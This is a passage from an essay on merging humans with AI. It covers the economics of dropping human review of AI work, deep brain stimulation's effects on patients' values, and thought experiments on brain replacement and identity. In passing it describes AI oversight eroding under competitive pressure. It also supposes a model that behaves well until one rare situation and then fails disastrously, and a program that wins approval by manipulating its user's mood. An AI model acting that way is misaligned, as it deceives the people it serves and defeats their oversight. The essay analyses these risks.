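Suppose a job takes ten hours, and one of those hours is a human check that nobody can shorten. If a machine does everything else infinitely fast, the job still takes an hour, so it can never be more than ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law again. If *h* is the human share of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, then:

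overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

With *h* at 10 per cent, the figures are:

| Speed-up of everything else | Time with the human check | Overall speed-up | Further gain from removing the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5.3 | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 | 12 times |
| 1,000 times | 1 hour 32 seconds | 9.9 | 112 times |

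The last column shows why a human step that adds little time today may later be dropped. At present speeds, removing the check saves a tenth of the time, and a sensible manager might well keep it. Once the machine is a hundred times faster, the check takes up over 90 per cent of the time, and a competitor without one finishes twelve jobs in sequence while a firm that keeps the check finishes one.

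The same arithmetic gives a company that has handed some of its work to AI a reason to hand over more. Suppose an AI led a quarter of a company's research, measured by working time, and people led the rest at their current speed. Making the AI's part instantaneous would speed up the whole by only about a third. (If the AI also helped with the work that people led, the limit would be looser.)

A firm can hire more reviewers, or have them check one job while the machine works on others. It can then finish more jobs per day, but each job still takes at least an hour. That delay hardly matters when designing a building, but it could be decisive when stopping a cyberattack. A firm can also check only a sample of jobs, which saves time by removing people from the rest.

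The human step may even get longer, so a check that takes an hour now could later take a week. niplav points out that a more capable AI may think in increasingly alien abstractions, which someone has to translate into human concepts before a person can judge them.

### Why firms and states would drop the check

A firm gains from a human check if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the check does. Suppose reviewers catch one serious mistake in every hundred jobs, and each mistake would cost $10,000. The check is worth $100 per job. If it costs $60 per job in wages and delay, the firm should keep it. If a better model makes only one such mistake in a thousand jobs, the check is worth $10 per job, and the firm loses money on it.

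Dropping the check could then be the right decision if the firm has measured the mistakes correctly and would pay for all of them. But some mistakes harm people outside the firm, who have no say in whether it keeps its reviewers. Others are too rare to show up in the firm's records. A model that behaved well in a million ordinary jobs and disastrously in one unusual situation would look very safe until that situation arose.

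A manager under pressure can cut the reviewer's hour to ten minutes, then to one minute, without the firm ever formally deciding to remove anyone. The reviewer still approves every job but can no longer understand what they are approving. A person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues looked at, but that is weak evidence of how much the person contributed.

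Governments face the same pressure and are less able to accept a disadvantage. Two rival states might both prefer that officers approve every military action an AI proposes, but each would fear losing to an opponent that had secretly stopped requiring approval. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it much harder to verify that a foreign officer really considers each decision, since a state could change its software in an afternoon. If neither side can check, each has a reason to stop requiring approval before the other does.

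Competition of this kind would occur within a merged mind, between its human and machine parts. De Garis worried that the biological share would become insignificant. The chess and laboratory results suggest that the human part could be worse than insignificant, making the whole perform less well than the machine would alone.

### Whether a tighter link would help

Supporters of merging can reply that the humans and machines in all of these teams were only loosely connected. Kasparov complained that in 1998 he had little time to consult his engine during a game. In 2014 teams lost time entering moves by hand, while engines kept calculating during their opponents' turns. After the 2017 tournament, one engine developer warned that mouse slips and dropped connections would dominate the results unless they were prevented. A direct link to the brain could remove most of these delays and errors,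 and Buterin's loop of milliseconds is meant to do that.

But a faster link would not fix bad judgement. The people who overruled the AI on fake reviews saw its answer and rejected it when they shouldn't have. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanation or its level of confidence. Correspondence players have days for every move, so saving a few seconds would barely help them.

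A merge might still improve judgement if it let a person sense the AI's uncertainty in a way that a number on a screen doesn't convey. An experiment could detect this fairly easily using a task with room for improvement at which the AI alone beats the person alone. The closely linked team would have to beat the AI, not just the person or a team using a keyboard. Researchers should also test a loosely linked team with a sensible division of work, since any gain might come from the division of work rather than the close link.

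Researchers could test part of this without surgery by giving volunteers the same AI through a slow text window, a fast one, and a display that follows their gaze. They could then measure whether a better link reduces how far the team falls short of the AI working alone. If the shortfall shrank steadily and the team then outperformed the AI, that would support merging. The team's lead would also have to last when the researchers switched to a newer AI, because human-computer chess teams once had a lead too and lost it as chess programs improved.

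### Law and preference

Human chess is thriving, which suggests that people sometimes prefer a weaker human performance to a perfect one. *Man and machine* (McShane, May 2025) reports that an engine beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 in fast games despite starting each one without a knight. Yet two people, Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, are now playing for the 2026 world championship, and their mistakes are part of what makes the match worth watching. In the ninth game, both ran very short of time, and Gukesh was close to losing when Sindarov blundered and let Gukesh draw (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 9*, 2026).

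However, human chess has survived by banning engines during games. Players may train with them, but websites run software to catch anyone who consults one while playing. Correspondence chess allows engines, and the games in its last world final didn't decide a winner. Human chess survives because people prefer unaided players, and that preference offers little protection to a merged mind.

People may have a similar preference in parts of life where it matters who decides. A defendant might want a human judge even if a program made fewer errors. But few people would insist on a slower, partly human mind to design a bridge or find a drug, and supporters want expanded intelligence for these kinds of work.

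Law can keep a person involved even where people wouldn't choose it. If every firm in a market must have a doctor approve each prescription, no firm loses business to the others by doing so. AI would still be useful there, since teams did much better than people alone. Patients would miss out on whatever a faster system could have achieved, and they might reasonably object if that included saving lives. The law would also need to cover competitors abroad and require a real review rather than just a signature.

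A merge would make such a law much harder to enforce. An inspector can find out whether a doctor opened a scan and how long she spent on it. But if the doctor's thinking ran partly in a machine, and she couldn't tell which thoughts came from the machine, she might honestly swear that she had made the decision herself when the machine had made it.

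## Deep brain stimulation and whether a person's values survive an implant

A machine joined to someone's brain might change what they want as well as what they think. Some evidence comes from *deep brain stimulation*, which surgeons have used for decades. Implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to structures far below the brain's surface. The FDA approved the treatment for Parkinson's disease in 2002. *He's Back so I'm Not Alone* (Thomson, Segrave and colleagues, 2020) cites a manufacturer's figure that more than 150,000 people had received a device by 2019. Deep brain stimulation provides the best human evidence on whether an implant can alter a person's values, because doctors can turn the current down and see whether the patient changes back.

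Deep brain stimulation provides only indirect evidence about merging. The patients are ill, many take drugs that affect motivation, and the pulses carry no ideas. But if such simple stimulation can change what people want, a device that exchanged thoughts with the brain probably could too.

### How the current reaches motivation

A surgeon places thin leads, usually one on each side of the brain, and connects them under the skin to a battery-powered stimulator near the collarbone. Each lead has several electrical contacts. In Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a structure about a centimetre long, though the globus pallidus interna is also used. Doctors also use stimulation for other movement disorders and, more experimentally, for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

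Nobody knows exactly how deep brain stimulation works. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes one hypothesis, which is that the current quiets the neurons around the electrode, much as destroying them would, but only while the current flows.

*Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) describes three zones in the subthalamic nucleus. The upper outer zone deals mainly with movement, another with thinking, and the lower inner zone connects to regions involved in mood and impulse control. The zones are so close together that current meant for the movement zone can spread to the others.

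After the operation, a clinician chooses which contacts to use and the strength, length and frequency of the pulses (typically more than 130 per second). Four contacts, 100 strengths, 10 pulse lengths and 20 frequencies would give 80,000 possible settings, so specifying one would take only about 16 bits. The best Neuralink users could send that much in under two seconds. A device can therefore change someone's mood with little bandwidth, even if improving their thinking would take a great deal.

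### The Dutch patient

The best-known case comes from the Netherlands. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus for three years. The stimulation let him move, but it also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help, and his doctors judged him mentally incompetent.

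When doctors adjusted the patient's stimulator, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he couldn't leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off and he was competent to decide. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

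The case shows that an implant can drastically change how someone judges and behaves. It is weaker evidence that an implant can permanently replace someone's values, because the man's judgement came back when the doctors changed the settings. The current seems to have overridden his usual way of deciding without erasing it. This would have been little comfort to his family, because the stimulator was going to stay on while he was in the ward.

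### Which self should decide

His doctors followed the choice he made with the stimulator off, because only then could he understand the decision. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, the philosopher Walter Glannon agrees and compares the choice to an advance directive, in which a person with early dementia, while still competent, says how doctors should treat them later. But dementia takes away competence slowly and permanently, whereas this man would lose his as soon as the stimulator was turned on and could regain it whenever someone turned it off. Glannon notes that the man paradoxically used his autonomy to give it up, along with his ability to change his mind. Glannon therefore thinks the doctors should have offered to turn the stimulator off from time to time and ask him again, unless he had competently refused that offer in advance.

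One objection is that the man wasn't a neutral judge without stimulation either, because he was bedridden and may have been desperate enough to accept almost anything that let him move. Glannon replies that the man showed no obvious sign of a mood disorder, and that mild depression doesn't usually stop people from understanding a medical choice. Competent people can also disagree about how much a clear mind is worth. Glannon contrasts the man with Sigmund Freud, who had a painful cancer of the mouth and for years refused anything stronger than aspirin because he wanted to think clearly.

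Another philosopher, Felicitas Kraemer, suggested that the man might have felt more like himself when he was stimulated. That would change the case, because the manic state could then be the real one. But *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls her interpretation speculative because it isn't based on anything the patient said.

The Dutch case could be settled because the man was competent in only one of his two states. The decision would have been harder if he had been competent in both and wanted different things in each. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman called Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. With the stimulator on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. She fully understands both options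 in both states.

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to ask such patients twice, once with the current on and once with it off. They would treat the preference as unaffected by the stimulation if the answers match. This is a simple and sensible check, though it would miss any change that persisted after the current stopped. If the answers differ, someone still has to decide which one to follow.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, would judge whether a desire is authentic by looking at the person's history. They think someone's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together, and they favour values that last over those that come and go with the stimulation. They are arguing against Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who think we can tell whether a desire is authentic by looking at the person at a single moment. But if an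 implant may have altered all of someone's present values, we can't use those values to check one another.

A person's history can also be a poor guide to who they really are. Nyholm and O'Neill give the example of someone who has had severe OCD for so long that obsessions have become part of their life story, but who might be more truly themselves without those obsessions. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu can accept this, because they allow even a radical change if it grows out of values the person already had. On one reading of *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge changes in this way, by discovering what mattered to him all along.

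A patient could also decide in advance by signing a "Ulysses contract", named after the hero who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. The patient might use it to instruct doctors to reduce the current if the patient started gambling, whatever the patient said at the time. The Online Ethics Center notes that it is hard to predict when stimulation will take away someone's autonomy, and hard to decide when a doctor or legal representative should step in.

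### How often people change

Few patients have to make a choice like the Dutch man's. About one in ten people with subthalamic stimulation develops unwanted changes in mood or behaviour, such as euphoria, irritability, reckless spending or a greatly increased sex drive. Clinicians can usually correct these by adjusting the settings.

Pomes and colleagues reviewed 16 studies published between 2015 and 2024, with 10 to 149 patients each and up to 17 years of follow-up. In the first year, some patients became hypomanic (mildly manic) or more impulsive, especially when the current reached the inner part of the nucleus, but these states tended to pass. Later, apathy and depression were the greater concern. In one large group, 3 per cent of patients were apathetic before surgery and 25 per cent about six years after it. Other studies found no increase in apathy after six months, or found that mood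 was stable after five and eight years. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and Silva, 2024), an earlier review of 11 studies, also found that depression was the most common psychiatric disorder after surgery. Only two of those studies reported mania alone.

Apathy may be a better model than mania of what merging with a machine could do to someone's values, though philosophers give it less attention. Mania alarms the people around a patient, but an apathetic patient may stop visiting his grandchildren while still saying that they matter more than anything. The trial plan *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study* cites estimates that 21 to 78 per cent of patients become apathetic, a range so wide that the studies are very unlikely to be measuring the same thing in similar patients.

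Part of the apathy probably comes from changes in medication. Parkinson's drugs replace or imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and motivation, and doctors usually lower the dose once stimulation is working. But *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology* cites a meta-analysis in which apathy rose after subthalamic stimulation whether or not doctors had lowered the dose.

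The drugs can change people's motivation at least as much as the stimulation does. Some patients who take them start gambling compulsively, and an implant can give them back their self-control. In the large group that Pomes and colleagues describe, most disorders of this kind became less common in the years after surgery, probably because the patients needed less medication.

Results on impulsivity depend on which kind is measured. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* reports an experiment on twenty patients, tested with and without their drugs and with and without stimulation. Drugs and stimulation together made them worse at holding back a movement. Neither affected how much evidence they gathered before deciding, or how willing they were to wait for a larger reward. In another experiment, which Pomes and colleagues cite, stimulation made patients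 take fewer risks in a gambling task.

### Whether the current is to blame

In 2018 the philosopher Frederic Gilbert, with John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, argued that ethicists had inflated a "bubble" of claims that deep brain stimulation changes personality. Of the 64 studies they found based on first-hand research with patients, only 21 reported changes in personality, identity, autonomy or the sense of self. Gilbert's team judged that 8 of those 21 provided significant evidence, but none of the 8 had a control group. *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), their reply to critics, warns that unfounded claims could frighten people away from a treatment that would help them.

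Skeptics are right that a few striking cases have supported a very large literature. They also compared the 168 patients in the studies with the roughly 150,000 who had received implants, to suggest that personality changes were extremely rare. Critics replied that nobody had asked the other patients whether they had changed. When Gilbert interviewed patients, 47 per cent described some estrangement from themselves. The group was small and may not represent patients in general, but the result makes it hard to defend the claim that such changes are extremely rare.

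Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), who treat patients themselves, side with Gilbert in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*. They quote one of his interviewees, who said "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me" after a clinician turned up the current. The patient also knew the cause and that it was "fixable". Kubu and colleagues call this a side effect rather than a personality change, because a personality is a lasting pattern and this went away. That makes sense in a clinic, where someone will soon adjust the stimulator. It is less reassuring for a device that nobody intends to turn down, because a side effect can last as long as the current does.

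In interviews, some patients also describe feeling restored. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises interviews that Thomson and colleagues held with 11 patients and their carers before surgery and nine months later. Parkinson's itself had damaged patients' sense of who they were, and stimulation made some of them feel like the person they had been before the illness. In *Becoming more oneself?*, De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had stimulation for OCD. Some felt more like themselves, while others noticed new behaviour that seemed alien to them. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* points out that changing the person may be the whole purpose of psychiatric treatment, because someone free of obsessions can act on what they care about.

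Comparing stimulation with another treatment suggests how much the disease contributes to personality change. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* covers 17 patients with stimulators and 15 with pumps that deliver a Parkinson's drug into the gut. Looking back, 11 of the stimulator patients and 10 of the pump patients said they had become less conscientious. Because the proportions are almost the same, stimulation is unlikely to be the main cause of that change. But the groups were small, most of the pump patients had started treatment much more recently, and people remember their former personalities imperfectly.

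It might seem that doctors could settle the matter by switching the stimulator on and off. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, explain why this often fails. Suppose that a patient's personality returns to normal whenever the current is off. What doctors can conclude depends on what happens when it is on:

| Symptoms improve with the current on? | Personality changes with the current on? | What this suggests |
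|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The current changes the person directly |
| Yes | No | Relief from symptoms doesn't have to change the person |
| Yes | Yes | Either the current or the relief could be the cause |

Many of the reported cases belong in the last row. Someone who can suddenly walk, drive and go out alone may become more assertive, and a spouse used to being a carer may find this difficult. To separate the effects of stimulation from those of recovery, researchers would need a control group who had recovered just as much without stimulation, but such people hardly exist because doctors usually offer stimulation when other treatments have stopped working. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, also list the lack of randomised trials among the main weaknesses of the research.

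Pugh and colleagues think the cause of a change matters less than whether the change is bad. That is reasonable for a patient, but the cause matters a great deal to anyone using these cases to predict what a merge would do, because a healthy volunteer would have no disease to recover from. The best evidence that current alone can cause such changes comes from patients whose mania begins when a clinician raises the current or switches the contact and ends when the clinician reverses the adjustment, while their movement stays good.

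### Traits and values

Someone can become louder, more irritable or more impulsive and still care about the same things. Most of the studies measured such moods and traits, so they provide little direct evidence about values. De Haan's interviewees disliked some of their new behaviour but didn't think the treatment had changed what they valued.

Kubu's team came closest to measuring values. Before surgery, patients with Parkinson's listed what they hoped to do afterwards, such as keep working or go to a grandson's football games, and ranked these goals. Within three months most had changed their rankings, but the changes were slight and were not significantly related to how much the treatment had helped patients reach each goal. Kubu and colleagues concluded that stimulation "did not change what participants value most". Patients also reported more control over their lives.

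This is encouraging, but the conclusion goes slightly beyond the result. The missing correlation can't rule out that the current itself shifted someone's priorities, because such a shift wouldn't necessarily follow how much they had improved. The goals were also broad, so the Dutch patient might have listed his family first in either state.

### Whether the person notices

Patients do not always notice or report changes in themselves. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people who were delighted with their improved movement and complained of no side effects. Their families reported that they were behaving badly, and changing the stimulation settings ended the hypomania. De Haan and colleagues cite a study in which relatives thought patients had become less likely to think before acting, while the patients rated themselves the same as before.

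Some patients notice that stimulation has changed them and approve of the change. While overstimulated, a retired government administrator in Australia became preoccupied with sports betting and bought a sports car in an online auction. He later attributed the urges to boredom and his own free will, said his brain had become more active, and didn't want the stimulation turned down.

Pugh and colleagues point out a difference from medication that makes such changes harder to catch. A pill wears off, so a patient often decides whether to take the next one when the last has little effect. A stimulator usually runs all the time, so the patient has to decide whether to turn it off while the stimulation is influencing that decision.

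### When a program controls the current

An ordinary stimulator sends the same pulses until somebody changes the settings. In *closed-loop stimulation*, a program records brain activity and adjusts the pulses by itself. In February 2025, the FDA approved a Medtronic system that does this for Parkinson's disease.

In 2024 Carina Oehrn, Philip Starr and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported a trial in four people with Parkinson's who still had troublesome symptoms on standard stimulation. They found a brain rhythm in each patient that showed whether the medication was working strongly or wearing off, and programmed the stimulator to lower the current in the first case and raise it in the second. The patients used this adaptive stimulation and their usual fixed stimulation in random order, without knowing which was on. Adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time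 they spent each day with their most bothersome symptom. Four patients are too few to show how well it would work in general, but the random order and the blinding make it unlikely that expectation explains the result.

Another team at the same university used the method to treat mood. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues described a woman with severe depression that other treatments hadn't relieved. They first recorded from temporary electrodes for ten days and found that fast activity in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, rose when her symptoms were worse. They also found a site where stimulation made her feel better. When the permanent device detected the amygdala activity, it stimulated that site for six seconds, up to 300 times a day, or half an hour in all. Her score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 soon after they turned the device on, and to below 10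 over the following months, which counts as remission. The report shows that the method is feasible, but it can't establish how often it works because it covered only one patient and had no comparison group.

She benefited enormously, and an antidepressant also acts on mood without the patient's consent each time. But unlike a pill, the program classifies her present state as needing correction, hundreds of times a day. The researchers based that classification on her own reports of how she felt, though a signal that goes with depression might also appear when she has good reason to be sad. If the program couldn't distinguish the two, it might cut short her grief for a friend, or make her feel better about a job she ought to leave.

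The program also acts before she can form an opinion. A patient with fixed stimulation can compare life with the current on and off. With a closed loop that works well, she rarely enters the bad state, so she has little chance to consider whether part of it deserved her attention. Her doctors can still pause the device and look at its records, and in this case the program's task was narrow enough for them to understand. A program with more freedom could learn to win its user's approval by changing their mood, as the machine part of Kurzweil's merged mind might.

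### Applying this to a device that people think with

A merge could almost certainly shift a person's motivation, as deep brain stimulation can. Stimulation through a few contacts at one steady rhythm can make a cautious man run up debts, even though nobody designed it to affect his judgement. A device with a million connections to the cortex could do this in far more ways, by accident or on purpose. Better targeting would help, as it does now when clinicians steer the current away from the regions involved in mood, but that works because movement and mood are partly separate in the brain. Planning depends on what a person wants, so an implant that helped with planning could hardly avoid the circuits involved in wanting.

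People would also find the changes harder to notice. The Parkinson's patients had relatives who remembered them and could see that something was wrong. A merged person might take up strange projects, give up old friends, and tell their family that there were excellent reasons the family couldn't follow. Sometimes that would be true, because people who learn a great deal do change their minds, and relatives would have no easy way to tell this from a fault in the device. Slow change over many upgrades would be even harder to detect.

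Reversibility is the least likely of the three to carry over to a merge, and it is already limited. Meier and D'Sa note that some effects take hours to fade, and that the electrodes leave scars and may cause lasting changes in the brain. Some people with depression have relapsed when their stimulator stopped, and *Persistence of mania after cessation of stimulation following subthalamic deep brain stimulation* reports a patient whose mania continued after stimulation ended. Still, most patients get their former state of mind back, along with their symptoms. After years of a merge, the person would have no complete former mind to return to, whether they switched the device off or lost it against their will.

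Meier and D'Sa suggest asking people twice, which would be worth doing early in a merge, while the person could still manage without the device. The person could write down what they cared about before the merge. Every few months, they could then spend a week disconnected and see whether they still agreed with what they had been doing.

The rule that settled the Dutch case would give the wrong result once a person had merged with a machine. The patient's doctors had him decide in the state in which he was more competent, which was with the stimulation off. A merged person would be more competent with the device on, and might not even be able to follow the question with it off. The same rule would therefore have them decide in the state that the machine had influenced.

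## Replacing a brain part by part: a thought experiment about identity and values

A patient with a stimulator keeps nearly all of their brain, so turning it off usually restores the personality their family knew. The most complete merge would leave no brain to go back to. Philosophers explore this with a thought experiment in which machine parts replace a brain piece by piece while its owner goes on living and talking. They mostly ask whether the person at the end is the same person who started. For everyone else, it matters more whether that person still cares about the same things, and the two questions can have different answers.

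### Swapping neurons one at a time

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a tiny robot that attaches itself to one neuron and learns how it responds to its neighbours. Once the robot can imitate the neuron well enough, it replaces it, and may send the computing by radio to a machine elsewhere. Robots repeat this until no neurons are left. Chalmers sees this as a practical matter because he thinks people who want to match the speed of machines will probably have to give up their biological core in the long run.

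His argument assumes that every replacement part responds to every signal exactly as the original would have. The result is a *functional isomorph*, a system with the same pattern of causes and effects in a different material, so it would behave just as the brain would have.

Consciousness could do one of three things during the process. It could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.

If conscious experience vanished suddenly during the replacement, replacing one particular part must have ended it. Engineers could then replace that part in ten smaller steps and see whether experience still vanished at a single step. Repeating this would lead either to gradual fading or to a single neuron, or a piece of one, whose replacement ends all experience. Chalmers finds the second outcome extremely unlikely.

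If consciousness instead faded gradually, a person halfway through the replacement might experience the world in black and white, yet name every colour correctly and insist that nothing had changed, because the parts that produce speech would work as before. They would be badly wrong about their own experience even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that full consciousness most likely remains throughout.

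Chalmers's argument rests on what seems plausible, and biological theorists, who think only living tissue can be conscious, can accept that consciousness would fade without the person noticing. People with Anton syndrome are similarly wrong about their own experience, insisting that they can see although they are blind. But their brains are damaged, whereas the half-replaced brain works perfectly, so the comparison weakens his argument only slightly.

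Chalmers also predicts that people will stop doubting once their friends have been through the procedure and seem normal. He is probably right, but their friends' apparent normality would be poor evidence, since a perfect duplicate would seem normal whether or not it was conscious.

### Dave after a hundred months

Even if consciousness continues, it might belong to somebody new. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave, who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced each month for 100 months. The argument that Dave survives has two premises:

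1. After each month's replacement, Dave is the same person he was the month before.
2. If that is true of every month, the fully artificial Dave at the end is the original Dave.

The first premise is hard to deny, since replacing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't seem enough to kill anyone. If 1 per cent seems too much, the argument can use single neurons instead, which people lose all the time. The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*.

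The argument has the same form as an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains one by one leaves no heap. Survival might also come in degrees, in which case Dave dies a little every month. Chalmers replies that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so the same reasoning would mean that everyone is already slowly dying.

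Chalmers's second argument is that if Dave stays awake throughout and each moment of experience runs into the next, there is a single stream of consciousness, which is very strong evidence of a single person. He is therefore "reasonably confident" that people could survive gradual replacement, which he calls "certainly the safest method" of uploading.

Chalmers is much less sure that Dave would survive if his brain were scanned and copied all at once. If the scan left the original Dave alive, most people would say that the copy was somebody else, and it is hard to see why killing the original would turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter. About 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent that the traveller dies.

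### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks people who merge with machines may be killing themselves without knowing it. In a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), she starts from *essential properties*, the characteristics a thing must have for as long as it exists. A person who loses one ceases to exist, however well the resulting mind works. Philosophers disagree about which properties are essential to a person. If the brain's living matter is one of them, replacing the brain ends the person. If the essential properties are memories and personality, the person may survive a change of material but not a large enough change of character.

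Many supporters of merging hold what Schneider calls *patternism*, the view that a person is the pattern of computation in their brain. She tests it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a dying man, Jake Sullivan, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up in the new body, but after the scan succeeds he is still in the scanner and still dying. He and the android both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be Jake, so having the pattern isn't enough to make someone Jake. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow an unbroken path through space and time, which would make the man in the scanner the real Jake and the android an impostor.

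Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, apply this to an imaginary product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They doubt that any experiment could settle which theory of identity is right, because the customer, a duplicate and an upload would all remember the same childhood and claim to be the same person. They recommend "metaphysical humility", and want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about identity to customers, much as genetic counsellors explain a test. They also advise people to add artificial parts to healthy brain tissue, not replace the tissue.

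| | Chalmers | Schneider |
|---|---|---|
| Can artificial parts support consciousness? | Very probably, if they work exactly like the originals | Nobody knows yet |
| Does a person need their original brain tissue? | Probably not | Possibly |
| Is a matching mental pattern enough for survival? | Unsure about sudden copying, fairly confident about gradual replacement | No, because a pattern can have copies |
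| What should people do? | Choose gradual replacement over an increasingly slow brain | Add to the brain and keep the tissue |

The story of Jake does little to weaken Chalmers's position, because there is never a rival candidate for being Dave. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers makes this point against Schneider and her co-author Joseph Corabi, who had written of a dramatic moment when a computer assembles the data and the new mind is born. Gradual replacement has no such moment, since the new parts work with the old ones from the first month and any change of place happens one neuron at a time. A review of *Artificial You* in The Philosophers' Magazine likewise objects that patternism with a continuous path gives no principled way to distinguish uploading from the small, gradual enhancements that people would presumably survive.

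The remaining disagreement is about living tissue. Schneider has proposed a "chip test" to settle part of it. Surgeons would replace tissue in a region that supports consciousness with a chip, and the patient would report whether any experience was missing. This could expose a bad chip. But a chip that copied the tissue's function perfectly would produce the same reports as the tissue did, so the test can't answer Chalmers's question of whether experience would survive the replacement.

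However, a perfect copy of Dave's brain would leave him exactly as intelligent as before. People who want to become more intelligent need parts that do something new, which Chalmers's main argument doesn't cover. He briefly discusses enhancement, and thinks a person would survive a complete overhaul if each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the stage before. That condition doesn't directly compare the final version with the original.

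### What matters in survival

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped this debate, thought identity was the wrong thing to worry about. Suppose surgeons separate the two halves of someone's brain and put them in two bodies, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be identical to the original person, yet the operation seems nothing like dying. As Chalmers explains, Parfit concluded that what matters is a different relation, which he called R and which a person can have to both patients at once.

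R consists of psychological links. Some are direct, as when someone remembers yesterday or carries out last week's plan. Others are indirect and run through a chain of direct links. A woman of eighty may have forgotten being ten, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being ten. The chain between two distant times in a person's life can therefore stay unbroken even when almost no direct links between them remain.

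On this view, Dave needs to know how much of what he remembers, intends and loves would still be there in the mind at month 100, not whether that mind would be *him*. Chalmers suspects something more extreme, that without some deep fact about identity, nobody has a special reason to care about their own future self. He admits that he can't stop caring about his.

Identity matters even less to other people. If Dave is kind, an equally kind duplicate is as safe to live with as Dave. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that uploads guarding the world against dangerous AI would be useful even if they were different individuals from the originals or weren't conscious.

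### Extensions that grow into the brain

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes another way to replace a brain gradually, using an *exocortex*, an artificial extension that works like the brain's own cortex. The exocortex would help the brain at first, then take over more of its work as the brain aged, until the person existed only in the extension.

The plan assumes that all regions of the cortex use variations of one basic method, that scientists understand fairly well how this method produces attention, and that information can move from one region to another. The evidence for the first assumption is surprisingly good. When researchers connected the eyes of young animals to the region that normally handles sound, it developed visual representations. Adults who wear a display that turns a camera's picture into touches on the tongue first feel tickling and then begin to see.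 But adult brains are less flexible than young ones, and an adult who loses the region for colour vision doesn't get colour back.

Sotala and Valpola explain attention by *biased competition*. The signals that reach a region of the cortex often fit several interpretations, and neighbouring regions favour one of them, so that the whole cortex settles on the same object. An exocortex that followed the same rule could influence the brain's interpretations and be influenced by the brain in turn. The two would learn from experience what each other's signals meant, probably over months or years. Sotala and Valpola think the artificial link would need at least millions of connections. The two halves of a brain share 200 to 250 million fibres.

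They expect that thinking with an exocortex wouldn't feel like anything in particular. Long-term memories already move from the hippocampus, where they first form, to the cortex, and nobody notices.

This explains why an extension built like the brain might preserve a person's values, as Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest. It would start without aims and develop them from years of signals from that person's brain. A program built quite differently would have its own standards for judging answers. If its answers were good, the brain would learn to defer to it, and the program's standards would gradually replace the person's.

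Even a brain-like extension could lose some of a person's motivations when the original brain dies. Much of what people want depends on structures beneath the cortex, and small electrical currents applied there can change a patient's motivation. Sotala and Valpola accept that engineers would have to replace these regions too. The original brain can supply the extension with hunger, fear and affection while it lives, but afterward the extension has to produce them itself. Nobody may know how well it does so until the original is gone and can no longer be used for comparison.

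A commercial merge would probably use a program that engineers trained on data rather than one that developed in a person's brain. Merge Labs, for example, plans to interpret its users' signals with OpenAI's models.

### Cyborg values

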